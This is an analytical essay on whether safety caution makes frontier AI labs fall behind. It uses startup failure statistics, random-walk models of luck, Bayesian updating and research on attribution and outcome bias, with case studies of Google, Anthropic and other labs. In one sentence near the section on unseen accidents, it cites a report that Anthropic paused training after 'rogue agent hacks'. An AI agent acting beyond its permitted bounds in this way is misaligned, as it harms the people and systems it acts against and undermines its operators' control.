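Some of these returns are estimates, because many acquisitions have no published price and some startups are listed as active for years without raising money. Kerr and colleagues assumed that the unpriced acquisitions returned 1.5 times the investment and that startups without new funding for three years returned a quarter of it. They found similar results under a wide range of other assumptions. They also cite an earlier study of eleven early-stage venture firms, in which 64% of investments ended at a loss.

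Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before founders are paid, so founders can get nothing from a sale even when investors lose nothing. If investors put $100 million into a company on these terms and it sells for $100 million, the investors break even and the founders get nothing. Hall and Woodward would count that company as a failure, but Kerr and colleagues would not.

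| Group | What counts as failure | Share that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US business establishments | Closed within one year | 22.1% | LendingTree |
| New US business establishments | Closed within five years | 48.6% | LendingTree |
| New US business establishments | Closed within ten years | 65.3% | LendingTree |
| Founders of venture-backed companies | Received nothing at exit | Almost 75% | Hall and Woodward |
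| US startups with first venture funding in 1985–2009 | Ended at a loss to investors | About 55% | Kerr and colleagues |

### Choosing a comparison group

The failure rate to compare a frontier lab against depends on the industry, length of time and age of business chosen. LendingTree found that 70.0% of new establishments in the information industry, which includes publishing and data processing, closed within ten years, compared with 47.0% in farming, forestry and fishing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found nearly the same rate for an older group of information establishments, those that opened in March 2013, of which 29.1% survived ten years and 70.9% closed.

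Rankings by closure rate can even reverse depending on how long businesses are followed. In LendingTree's data, Washington State has the country's lowest closure rate after one year (17.5%) and the highest after five (57.8%). The two figures describe businesses that opened in different years, but Axios also ranked Washington last for five-year survival among businesses that opened a year earlier, so the poor five-year result is probably not a fluke.

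A business's risk of closing falls with age because the weakest businesses close early. About half of new establishments close within five years, but 69.5% of those that reach their fifth year also reach their tenth, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. At those rates, Anthropic had a 51% chance of closing within five years when it was founded, and a 30% chance of closing within the next five when it turned five in 2026.

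Neither number is a sensible forecast for Anthropic. Most new establishments are small, and many are shops, clinics or building firms. LendingTree's analyst attributes the information industry's high closure rate to crowding, because the industry is cheap and easy to enter. Training a leading model, by contrast, is among the most expensive things a new company can attempt. Two of the five frontier developers, Google and Meta, are also much larger than their AI labs and could keep a lab open for many years after it had fallen behind.

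Venture-backed startups are a better match in one respect, because their investors also make large bets on uncertain technology. But Kerr and colleagues note that these investors prefer businesses they can test cheaply before committing much money. Venture investors tried funding solar power and biofuel companies, which have to build large plants to show that their technology works, and then mostly withdrew. Frontier labs also have to prove their technology at large scale, so the figures for venture-backed startups come mainly from companies with a different kind of risk than theirs.

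The venture rate also depends on how investors choose to invest. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average payoff is $100, so it isn't worth funding outright. But suppose a test can identify the one project in ten that has a 10% chance of success. With 100 such projects, the investor stops 90 after the test, spends $1,100 on the other ten, and earns $10,000 from the one that works. If each test costs less than $89, the investor makes money even though 99 of the 100 projects fail. A high failure rate in such a group is evidence that investors were willing to try long shots, not that the founders made avoidable mistakes.

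### Startups that set out to build leading models

A closer comparison group is the startups that set out to train leading AI models. Ten well-known ones, founded in the United States or Europe since 2019, are listed below. The reasons given come from the companies' own statements or from press reports at the time.

| Company | Founded | Safety stance before the result | What happened | Reason given |
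|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Stressed European independence and explainable answers | By September 2024, shifted from building leading language models to helping customers use AI | A European language model was not enough of a business |
| Stability AI | 2019 | Released its image models' weights for anyone to download | Founder resigned in March 2024 and new investors took over; image models continued | Founder wanted to work on decentralised AI; press reported unpaid bills |
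| Anthropic | 2021 | Presented itself as a safety company and published rules for dangerous models in 2023 | Led several indexes in November 2026 | No retreat |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Founders had left Google, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot | Google hired both founders in August 2024; company turned to other developers' models | Many more ready-made models had become available |
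| Adept | 2022 | No unusual restraint | Amazon hired founders and part of the team in June 2024; company stopped building its own leading models | Raising money for models would have taken too much attention |
| Inflection | 2022 | Chief executive publicly argued for containing AI | Microsoft hired him and most of the staff in March 2024; company turned to business customers | No working business model for its chatbot |
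| Mistral | 2023 | Released the weights of many models | Still training its own models in 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion | No retreat |
| xAI | 2023 | Founder had warned about AI, but the company showed no unusual restraint | SpaceX bought it in February 2026; still training its own models | No retreat |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Promised to release no product before safe superintelligence | Reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product | No retreat |
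| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Promised to share safety research, but announced no unusual restraint | Raised about $2 billion in 2025 | No retreat |

The list leaves out Conjecture, a London startup founded in 2022, because it worked on making AI safe and did not set out to build the most capable models. Counting it as a cautious lab that stayed small would make caution look worse. The list also leaves out Chinese developers and any small company that gave up without making the news.

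Four of the ten companies (Aleph Alpha, Character.AI, Adept and Inflection) gave up trying to build leading models of their own. That is 40%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. If giving up is a fair proxy for stalling, the stall rate for such companies could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

The four companies would look different under the other definitions of failure. None of them closed when it changed course. Press reports said that Inflection's investors got back slightly more than they invested, so it would not count as a loss under Kerr and colleagues' definition. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, whose founders were major shareholders, so they would be among the quarter of founders who made money in Hall and Woodward's study.

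Only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence clearly count as safety-focused labs. Neither gave up, compared with four of the other eight companies. This is very weak evidence that caution helps a lab keep going. If we picked two of the ten companies at random, there would be a one in three chance that neither had given up. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of giving up is 0 to 84% for the two cautious labs and 16 to 84% for the other eight.

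The comparison also depends on how we classify single companies. If Inflection counts as cautious because of its chief executive's public warnings, one of three cautious companies gave up, compared with three of the other seven. If Safe Superintelligence also gave up, the cautious companies would have the worse record, with two of three giving up. The table shows Safe Superintelligence as it was in 2025, about a year after it opened, while the four companies that gave up took between two and five years. Its promise to release nothing also keeps it off every public leaderboard, so outsiders can't tell whether it has fallen behind.

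The reasons given for the four retreats mostly concern money and customers, and none of the companies blamed safety work. This is only weak evidence against the idea that caution causes startups to fail, because most of these companies weren't very cautious, and a company that is selling its technology or looking for new customers will choose its explanation carefully.

Detecting a modest effect would take many more companies. If 80% of cautious labs stalled and 70% of others did, a researcher would need about 290 labs of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

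### Whether money protects a lab

People who blame a lab's stall on its caution can object that startup failure rates don't apply to a company with tens of billions of dollars. A restaurant closes when it can't pay its rent, but a frontier lab can survive a bad year, hire new researchers and buy more chips. If it still falls behind, they would argue, something unusual must be wrong.

The objection is right about closure, since a 65% chance of shutting within ten years is far too high for Google's AI lab. Funding also partly reflects earlier success. Investors put the most money into companies whose first models worked, so a lab that has raised billions has already passed several tests that most startups fail.

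Large sums haven't reliably kept AI startups competitive, however. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Microsoft hired its chief executive nine months later. Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million in November 2023 and had changed its strategy within a year. Both sums were large at the time, though small by the standards of 2026, but the outcome depended on how much the companies' rivals could spend.

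If every frontier lab's budget doubled, each could train a bigger model, but their ranking might not change. With five labs, three are always outside the top two, however rich they are, so a failure rate based on rank depends partly on how many places people count as success. Closure rates are different because one business can stay open without another having to close.

Money makes it easier to recover. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta spent heavily on rebuilding and later returned to second place on one leaderboard. A startup in the same position might have had to sell itself. Lasting stalls are therefore probably rarer among rich labs than among startups, though there are too few labs and too little history to say how much rarer. Rich labs still often fall behind for a few months, as Google and xAI did when their flagship models were late.

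### Luck that lasts for years

Even if money, staff and strategy were equal, some labs would do better than others by luck. A training method may work on the first attempt at one lab and on the fifth at another. *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) shows that luck may not even out over several years, though many people expect it to.

Denrell uses a random walk, a process in which each random change adds to the total of the earlier ones. In his model, competing firms start out identical, and their costs then drift up and down at random. A firm whose costs have fallen keeps that advantage until new changes cancel it. The firms end up with lasting differences in profit, even though none was better at the start.

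Suppose two equally good labs start level, and each quarter a coin toss decides which of them gains a point. After 20 quarters, or five years, there is a 35% chance that one of the two has never been behind. If earlier points didn't count, a lab would have to win all 20 tosses to stay ahead throughout, and the chance of either lab doing that is about one in 500,000. People tend to think of luck in this second way, so they see a five-year lead as proof of skill.

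A longer contest doesn't make the two labs more likely to split their time in the lead evenly. Over a very large number of tosses, there is a 41% chance that one lab is ahead at least 90% of the time, and only a 13% chance that each lab is ahead between 40% and 60% of the time.

When random gains and losses compound, most firms can also do badly while the average does well. Suppose a firm's value rises by 50% or falls by 40% each year, with equal probability. After 20 years, only 25% of firms are worth more than when they began. The average value still grows by 5% a year, to 2.7 times the starting value, because a few lucky firms pull it up. Wibbens (2020), in *The Distribution of Long Term Firm Performance*, finds that a more careful model of this type closely matches the profits of real companies. In large samples of American and European firms, only 27% to 37% earned more than their cost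 of capital (the return investors could expect elsewhere) over twenty years.

A random model can match firms' profits even if those profits have real causes, because luck in such a model includes every cause the model leaves out, such as a talented engineer or a foolish merger. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a survey by Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), argues only that random variation is a simple explanation for several patterns that researchers had traced to systematic causes. An AI lab can likewise lag for a long time without any single lasting cause, such as a safety policy.

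Experienced investors are also poor at predicting which startups will succeed. Kerr and colleagues studied a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion and whose partners scored each startup when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation. The correlation may be higher across all applicants, since the firm only funded startups it already liked. But if the partners could barely predict which of those would succeed, someone who confidently explains a startup's failure afterwards is probably relying on hindsight.

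Researchers can estimate how long a run of good or bad results must last before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ivey Business Journal's *Where Have You Gone, Joe DiMaggio?* compares companies with DiMaggio, who got a hit in 56 baseball games in a row. If he had an 80% chance of a hit in each game, his chance of getting a hit in every one of any given 56 games would be about four in a million. His streak was too long for his ordinary ability and luck to explain, and the article argues that managers should ask whether the same is true of the companies they admire.

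In *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) tested whether luck could explain why some American companies stay near the top. They used data from 1965 to 2008 to estimate how often companies at each performance level move up or down from one year to the next. They then calculated how long companies would stay near the top if they moved at those rates by chance alone. More companies stayed there than chance predicted, so luck did not explain everything.

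The same method could apply to labs that fall behind. Suppose a lab drops to fourth place and stays there for another six quarters, long enough to count as a stall. If any lab in fourth place has an 80% chance of still being fourth a quarter later, the chance of staying there for six quarters in a row is 26%. That chance falls below 5% only after 14 quarters, or three and a half years. If the quarterly chance is 60% instead, it falls below 5% after six quarters.

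Nobody has estimated these figures reliably for AI labs. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands often, so positions at the top seem to change fast. Labs also copy one another's methods, which should make both leads and lags shorter than in a random walk. If so, an eighteen-month stall would be harder to attribute to luck in AI than in most industries. But people choose which lab to explain after seeing which one stalled, and at least one of five labs is more likely to have a long run of bad luck than a single lab picked beforehand. Even a stall too long to be explained by chance could have a cause other than safety work.

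### How far a stall should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone is undecided whether 70% of cautious labs stall, the same share as other labs, or whether caution raises the share to 80%. The 70% is invented, though it is close to several of the startup rates.

A cautious lab is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, times as likely to stall if caution holds labs back as it is if caution has little effect. Multiplying even odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 8 to 7, so seeing a cautious lab stall raises the probability that caution holds labs back from 50% to 53%. Success is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, times as likely if caution has little effect, so seeing a cautious lab succeed raises the probability that caution has little effect from 50% to 60%.

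A cautious lab's stall is only weak evidence that caution hurts a lab's chances, because most labs would stall either way. Successes are rarer, so each one is stronger evidence against that view. Someone who was 80% confident that caution hurts a lab's chances would move to 82% after a stall and to 73% after a success.

Claiming that caution does more harm wouldn't help the critic much. If the critic claimed that caution makes a stall certain, and 70% of other labs stalled, a cautious lab's stall would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as probable under that claim as it would be if caution had no effect. The stall would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 59%, while a single cautious lab's success would refute it.

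The rate at which other labs stall therefore matters a great deal. The table below varies only that rate and keeps the added risk from caution at ten percentage points.

| Stall rate if caution is cheap | Stall rate if caution is costly | Probability of "costly" after a stall | Probability of "cheap" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 53% |
| 40% | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| 70% | 80% | 53% | 60% |

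All three stall rates for the view that safety work does little to slow a lab are within the 12% to 74% range from the ten AI startups. If the critics are right that well-funded labs rarely stall, the top row is the most realistic, and a stall is more informative than a success. Even then, a single stall would make an undecided person only 60% confident that safety work slows labs.

The chance that caution was decisive in one particular stall is much lower. Suppose 100 cautious labs are in a world where caution doesn't affect the stall rate, which is 70%, and another 100 are in a world where caution raises it to 80%. In total, 150 labs stall. If caution never prevents a stall, ten of them would have kept their position without it. Someone who starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely and then sees a cautious lab stall should therefore put the chance that caution was decisive at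 ten in 150, or about 7%. As before, the chance is higher if caution prevents some stalls.

Several stalls would be stronger evidence than one. But if cautious labs have an 80% chance of stalling if caution holds them back and a 70% chance if it doesn't, someone would need to see about 22 independent stalls and no successes to go from 50% to 95% confidence that caution holds labs back. One success would cancel the evidence from about three stalls. The frontier has only five labs, and their results aren't independent.

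## Why caution is blamed for failure and seldom credited for success

People tend to blame a cautious lab's caution when it stalls, but credit its talent, product or money when it succeeds. Examples are easy to find, though nobody seems to have measured how common the pattern is.

Commentators have offered several explanations for Anthropic's rise that don't credit caution. In the summer of 2025, when the company's annualised revenue had roughly tripled in four months to nearly $4.5 billion, Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) described a business whose success or failure would depend on how good its technology was. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, reports a claim from the All-In podcast that President Biden's executive order on AI had made Anthropic an early winner and helped it sell to military and intelligence agencies.

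Such explanations can be true even if caution also helped, because most of caution's benefits reach a lab through its staff, products and investors. Outsiders will see a talented lab if ten excellent engineers join because of its safety practices, and a good product if customers trust its models to stay within their instructions. A pause, by contrast, looks like caution to everyone. So people can get every fact right and still blame caution for its drawbacks while crediting its benefits to talent and product.

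### When unequal blame and credit are justified

Caution sometimes deserves more blame for failures than credit for successes. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 cautious labs stall, compared with 50 of 100 others. How much blame and credit caution deserves there depends on how many labs it saves from stalling.

| Labs that caution saves | Labs that caution stalls | Share of the 60 stalls due to caution | Share of the 40 successes due to caution |
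|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 13% |
| 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 40 | 67% | 75% |

If caution never saves a lab, it causes some of the stalls and none of the successes. If it saves 20 labs, a stall and a success are equally likely to be due to it. If it saves more than 20, it accounts for a larger share of the successes than of the stalls, even though cautious labs still stall more often than others.

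Someone who blames caution when labs stall but never credits it when they succeed is assuming that caution hardly ever saves a lab. That assumption might be right, but it needs evidence, and looking only at labs that stalled won't provide any.

The evidence for caution's drawbacks is also better than the evidence for its benefits. A lab can say when it paused and what work it stopped, but nobody can observe whether an engineer joined because of the lab's caution. It is reasonable to be surer of the drawbacks, but not to assume that the benefits are zero because they are hard to measure.

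People judge caution unfairly when they apply one standard to failure and another to success. They may blame caution for a lab's delay if it contributed at all, but credit it for a lab's success only if it would have been enough on its own. Suppose one lab trails by twelve weeks, three of them due to safety tests, and another leads by twelve weeks, three of them due to recruits who came for its safety practices. Caution explains a quarter of each gap, so anyone who says it held back the first lab should also say it helped the second.

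### Picking out the unusual factor

People's judgments about causes kept departing from what psychologists once expected. The theory was that people find causes roughly as a statistician would, by checking which things occur together. To explain why John laughed at a comedian, they would ask whether other people laugh too, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before.

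Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people use such information to find what was abnormal about the case. Their first experiment showed that general knowledge affects how informative people find it. Hearing that most visitors to a supermarket buy something, for instance, adds little to what everyone knows. In their second experiment, these differences in informativeness predicted which causes people named.

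Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, adds that every "why" question implies a comparison. If people ask why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan instead of using conventional weapons, the usual answer is that an invasion would have cost many lives. If they ask why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer may be that it had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The war with Japan was necessary for the bombing, but people answering the first question treat it as background because the United States was at war with Japan whichever weapon it used.

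Suppose a cautious lab loses ten weeks to a shortage of chips and two weeks to safety tests, and every rival is short of chips too. If people ask why this lab is behind its rivals, they will probably blame the tests, because the tests set it apart. If they ask why it is behind this year when it was ahead last year, the tests can't explain the change, because the lab ran them in both years. Either answer may identify a real difference between the cases, but neither shows how many weeks of delay that difference caused.

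"Abnormal" can mean forbidden as well as rare. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that both kinds of abnormality influence which alternatives people think about, and so which causes they pick. In one experiment behind this theory, by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message but has no pens left. Participants mostly said that the professor had caused the problem, although both had taken one.

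People who think a company's job is to ship products will see a pause as the departure from the norm, but people who think labs should test for longer will see the rivals' haste as the departure. They may say the cautious lab fell behind because the others cut corners.

This preference for the unusual explains why people blame caution, but not why they fail to credit it, since a cautious lab is just as unusual when it succeeds. People probably also look for an obvious link between cause and effect. It's easy to see how a pause makes a model late, but explaining how one could put a lab ahead takes several more steps.

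### Judging a decision by its result

People also think worse of a decision when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when told the man lived and −0.05 when told he died.

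Across the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the successful decisions higher.

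Baron and Hershey also found that people judged a gamble more favorably when the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. If this carries over to AI, a lab that delays a model will look wise if a rival's early release ends in disaster and foolish if the rival prospers, even though the lab made the same decision in both cases.

Judging a decision by its outcome isn't always a bias, because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders rarely know what a lab's managers knew, so if the lab stalls, they should think slightly less of the managers' decisions. But they can't tell from the stall alone whether the bad decision was about safety or about chips, hiring or products.

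Outcome bias should favour caution when a cautious lab does well. It seldom does, perhaps partly because people investigate failures more than successes. Governments set up inquiries into accidents but, as Baron and Hershey note, not usually into policies that turned out well. When a lab stalls, reporters ask employees what went wrong, and someone mentions the safety reviews. Fewer people ask whether safety reviews contributed to a lab's success.

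### How companies explain their own results

Much of the information behind these judgements comes from the companies themselves. Bettman and Weitz (1983) studied managers' explanations in letters to shareholders and found that managers tended to credit good results to their own company and blame bad ones on circumstances. Their classification of the explanations seems reliable, since two independent judges agreed on 94.6% of them.

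Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same pattern in 208 annual reports from Singapore. Chen (2012), in *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls*, looked for it in 50,434 calls between American companies and investors. Chen used software to compare how often chief executives said words like "we" and "they". The executives used relatively more first-person words when earnings were good. The measure is crude, but in a sample of 80 calls it matched a human reader's classification 74% of the time.

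Managers needn't be lying when they do this. They expect their plans to work, so when a plan fails they look for something outside it that went wrong. Tsang found that the Singapore data strongly supported this kind of explanation over the idea that managers just want to look good, and that the original American data couldn't show which was right.

A safety delay doesn't fit neatly into either category. The lab chose it, yet it makes a bad result look honourable. A lab that tells investors it chose to slow down also sounds more in control than one whose chips arrived late. Salancik and Meindl compared chief executives' explanations over 18 years and found that managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable companies. They argue that these managers lacked real control and wanted to seem to have it.

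A stalled lab and its critics may both blame caution, the lab because it sounds responsible and the critics because they oppose caution. Each would have a reason to say this even if the lab's real problem were its chips, so their agreement would not be strong evidence, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

### Failures and accidents that nobody sees

Jerker Denrell argued in 2003 that people learn the wrong lessons from successful companies because they don't see the ones that failed. Krakovsky (2004) says he got the idea at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

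Suppose there are 100 bold labs and 100 cautious ones. Half the bold labs score 90 on some measure of success and half score 10, while the cautious labs all score 50. Both groups average 50. If the labs that score 10 then close, the surviving bold labs average 90, and boldness appears to lead to success.

Someone comparing the leading labs in 2026 won't count Adept, a startup that gave up building leading models. But such omissions probably have little effect at the top of the industry. Meta's trouble with Llama 4 and xAI's with Grok 5 made headlines, and neither company disappeared. Cautious startups that fail are left out of these comparisons too.

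Krakovsky reports that Denrell sees a second problem. Even when people know as much about the failures as about the successes, they call a decision visionary if it works and reckless if it doesn't. If the decision was to be cautious, the words might instead be "disciplined" and "timid".

Prevented accidents are even harder to see than failed companies. Suppose a six-week pause reduces the chance of a serious accident from 30% to 10%, and an accident would delay a lab by 30 weeks. The pause then prevents six weeks of delay on average, which equals its own length. If 100 labs pause, 70 would have had no accident anyway, 20 avoid one because of the pause, and ten have one despite it. At 90 labs, observers see a six-week delay and no accident, and they can't tell the 20 labs that the pause saved from the 70 that didn't need it. At the other ten, they see a delay and an accident, and conclude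 that the pause didn't work. The pause therefore appears to have set back all 100 labs, even though it causes no net delay on average.

Comparing labs is of limited help because cautious labs have accidents too. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Google's unreleased chatbots

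Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It described one, Meena, in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but it didn't open either to the general public. Two engineers who worked on them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had turned down their requests to release the chatbot because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

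Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a similar explanation at a staff meeting in December 2022. According to CNBC, he said Google was moving more conservatively because it faced much more reputational risk than a startup. This concern is partly about safety and partly about the brand. Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. It earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and people have less reason to click on those ads when a chatbot answers their questions directly.

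If caution was the reason Google fell behind, Google should have caught up once it stopped holding back. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, but Bard was widely seen as weaker than ChatGPT. Google took about two years to get a clear lead on Arena's general leaderboard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding chatbots can explain why Google was late to the market, but it doesn't directly explain why the products it then released weren't as good.

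Someone who blames caution can reply that the damage outlasted the policy, because by not releasing a chatbot Google had lost Shazeer and two years of user feedback. This is plausible, and if so, staff and feedback were mediators, the means by which caution slowed Google down. But Google also made other changes. It merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and it brought Shazeer back in 2024. Its recovery could be due to any of these changes or to the chips it already had, so it doesn't show that caution had been the problem.

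Google rushed to respond to ChatGPT with Bard. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. People could cite the loss as evidence either that Google had waited too long or that it should have waited longer.

When Google fell behind again in 2026, its employees talked about coding, morale and bureaucracy. The causes may have been different this time. But by 2026 Google no longer stood out for restraint, as it had in 2022 when it didn't release its chatbots, so few people would have thought to blame caution even if it had played some part.

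### The first Claude

Anthropic also held back a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now starting to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In other words, Anthropic hadn't wanted to advance the public frontier itself.

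By then ChatGPT was famous and OpenAI had an enormous lead among consumers. Observers could easily have blamed caution for Anthropic falling behind, although the company might have struggled to serve a popular chatbot in 2022 even if it had wanted to. It was a young startup with far less money than Google.

Later events refute the strongest version of that conclusion, that holding back its first model doomed Anthropic. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were the two companies dominating the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up.

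A weaker claim is still plausible, that the delay permanently lost Anthropic most of the consumer market. Big Technology reported in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that used its models in their own products, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on applications like ChatGPT. Losing consumers may even have helped Anthropic, if it pushed the company towards business customers and coding, which turned out to matter most in 2026. In that case, the delay would have contributed to Anthropic's success by luck, which wouldn't be a reason for another lab to copy it.

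Google and Anthropic both held back a chatbot in 2022 and trailed OpenAI in 2023, and each later led on some measure. In 2026 Anthropic was ahead, while Google's flagship was months late. Holding back a chatbot can't by itself explain such different outcomes.

### Whether Anthropic's record validates its strategy

People who favour caution can make the opposite mistake and treat a cautious lab's success as proof that caution works. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had made many mistakes but that "our track record validates the overall strategy". In this strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts responsible practices, job candidates and customers reward it, and rivals copy the practices to compete. The aim is to make AI less risky overall than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

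To know whether the strategy achieved that aim, one would have to know how careful OpenAI and Google would have been without Anthropic, and how fast they would have moved. Anthropic's revenue and its place on an index show at most that a lab can do some costly safety work and still lead.

The month before, Amodei had listed such sacrifices on X in reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz reprints the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Besides the Mythos delay, it includes filters against biological weapons that block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, while competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It also includes Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, even through other countries. Calvin had listed counterexamples, including deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and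 a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded some mistakes but thought his list far outweighed Calvin's.

In reply to the November claim, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite real downsides for the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act for reasons that aren't obvious from outside. If Anthropic had to hold back a model for a reason other than caution, the decision isn't evidence of caution, and the company's later success isn't evidence that caution helps a company succeed. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list had substantial downsides for Anthropic and doesn't regard them as schemes, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

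Mowshowitz's larger objection is to the strategy itself. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for the dangers ahead. He says Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and that it draws other labs into both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's commercial success is partly a drawback of the strategy.

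Survivorship bias is also a problem. Amodei can write about his company's record because the company did well. If ten safety-focused labs had started in 2021 and nine had failed, the tenth could still publish the same essay.

### Caution as marketing

Some critics don't believe the cautious statements are sincere. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of judging what companies say and thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking it. In June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't believe Anthropic's proposal for a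 coordinated slowdown was genuine.

Tech Trenches bases the charge on timing. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and his September essay ten days before the company released Claude Opus 5.5. The author writes, "I cannot prove anyone timed them, and I do not need to." But closeness to an event is weak evidence of planning, because it can happen by chance. If a company has one launch or financing event a month, evenly spaced, an essay published on a random day has about a three in four chance of landing within eleven days of one. Between September and November alone, Anthropic released several models, published its prospectus and listed its shares.

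There is also some evidence that the warnings hurt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's talk of danger had fuelled a public backlash, particularly against data centres. Anthropic needs data centres, so such a backlash would make the warnings a poor form of advertising. Amodei answered that his messaging was balanced, and that a fairer criticism would be that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

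Sincere concern about safety can also serve a company's interests. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but says the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. The motive matters less than the lab's actions when judging whether caution slowed it, because a lab that goes six weeks without pretraining loses the same amount of time whether its managers wanted to protect the public or impress it.

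The charge matters if it means that the lab never held anything back. Hot Air (2026), a conservative opinion site, reproduces a post on X claiming that Anthropic missed its pretraining schedule by six weeks and then presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint". If that's true, caution didn't cause the delay, and the delay can't later be used as evidence that caution made Anthropic fall behind. A critic who says in 2026 that the restraint is fake and in 2028 that it ruined the company has to give up one of those claims.

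### Views that no outcome could count against

People can explain any result in a way that protects their beliefs about caution. A critic can say that caution held back a stalled lab and that a successful lab would have done even better without it. A defender can say that caution helped a successful lab and that a stalled lab lost because its rivals were reckless. Someone who thinks caution is all marketing can say that the successful lab's marketing worked and that the stalled lab needed an excuse.

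Each of these explanations could be true in a particular case. But if a success wouldn't change how strongly a person holds a belief, a stall can't support that belief either. A person's confidence now has to equal the average of their possible later confidence levels, weighted by the chance of each result. Otherwise they would already expect to become more or less confident, and should change their mind now. So the critic in the earlier example, who would go from 80% to 82% after a stall, would have to become less confident after a success.

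The same applies to Amodei. If Anthropic's lead validates its strategy, losing the lead should count somewhat against it. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

### How the belief changes what labs do

Labs act on the belief that caution makes them fall behind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous models, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate, whatever its rivals did. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development.

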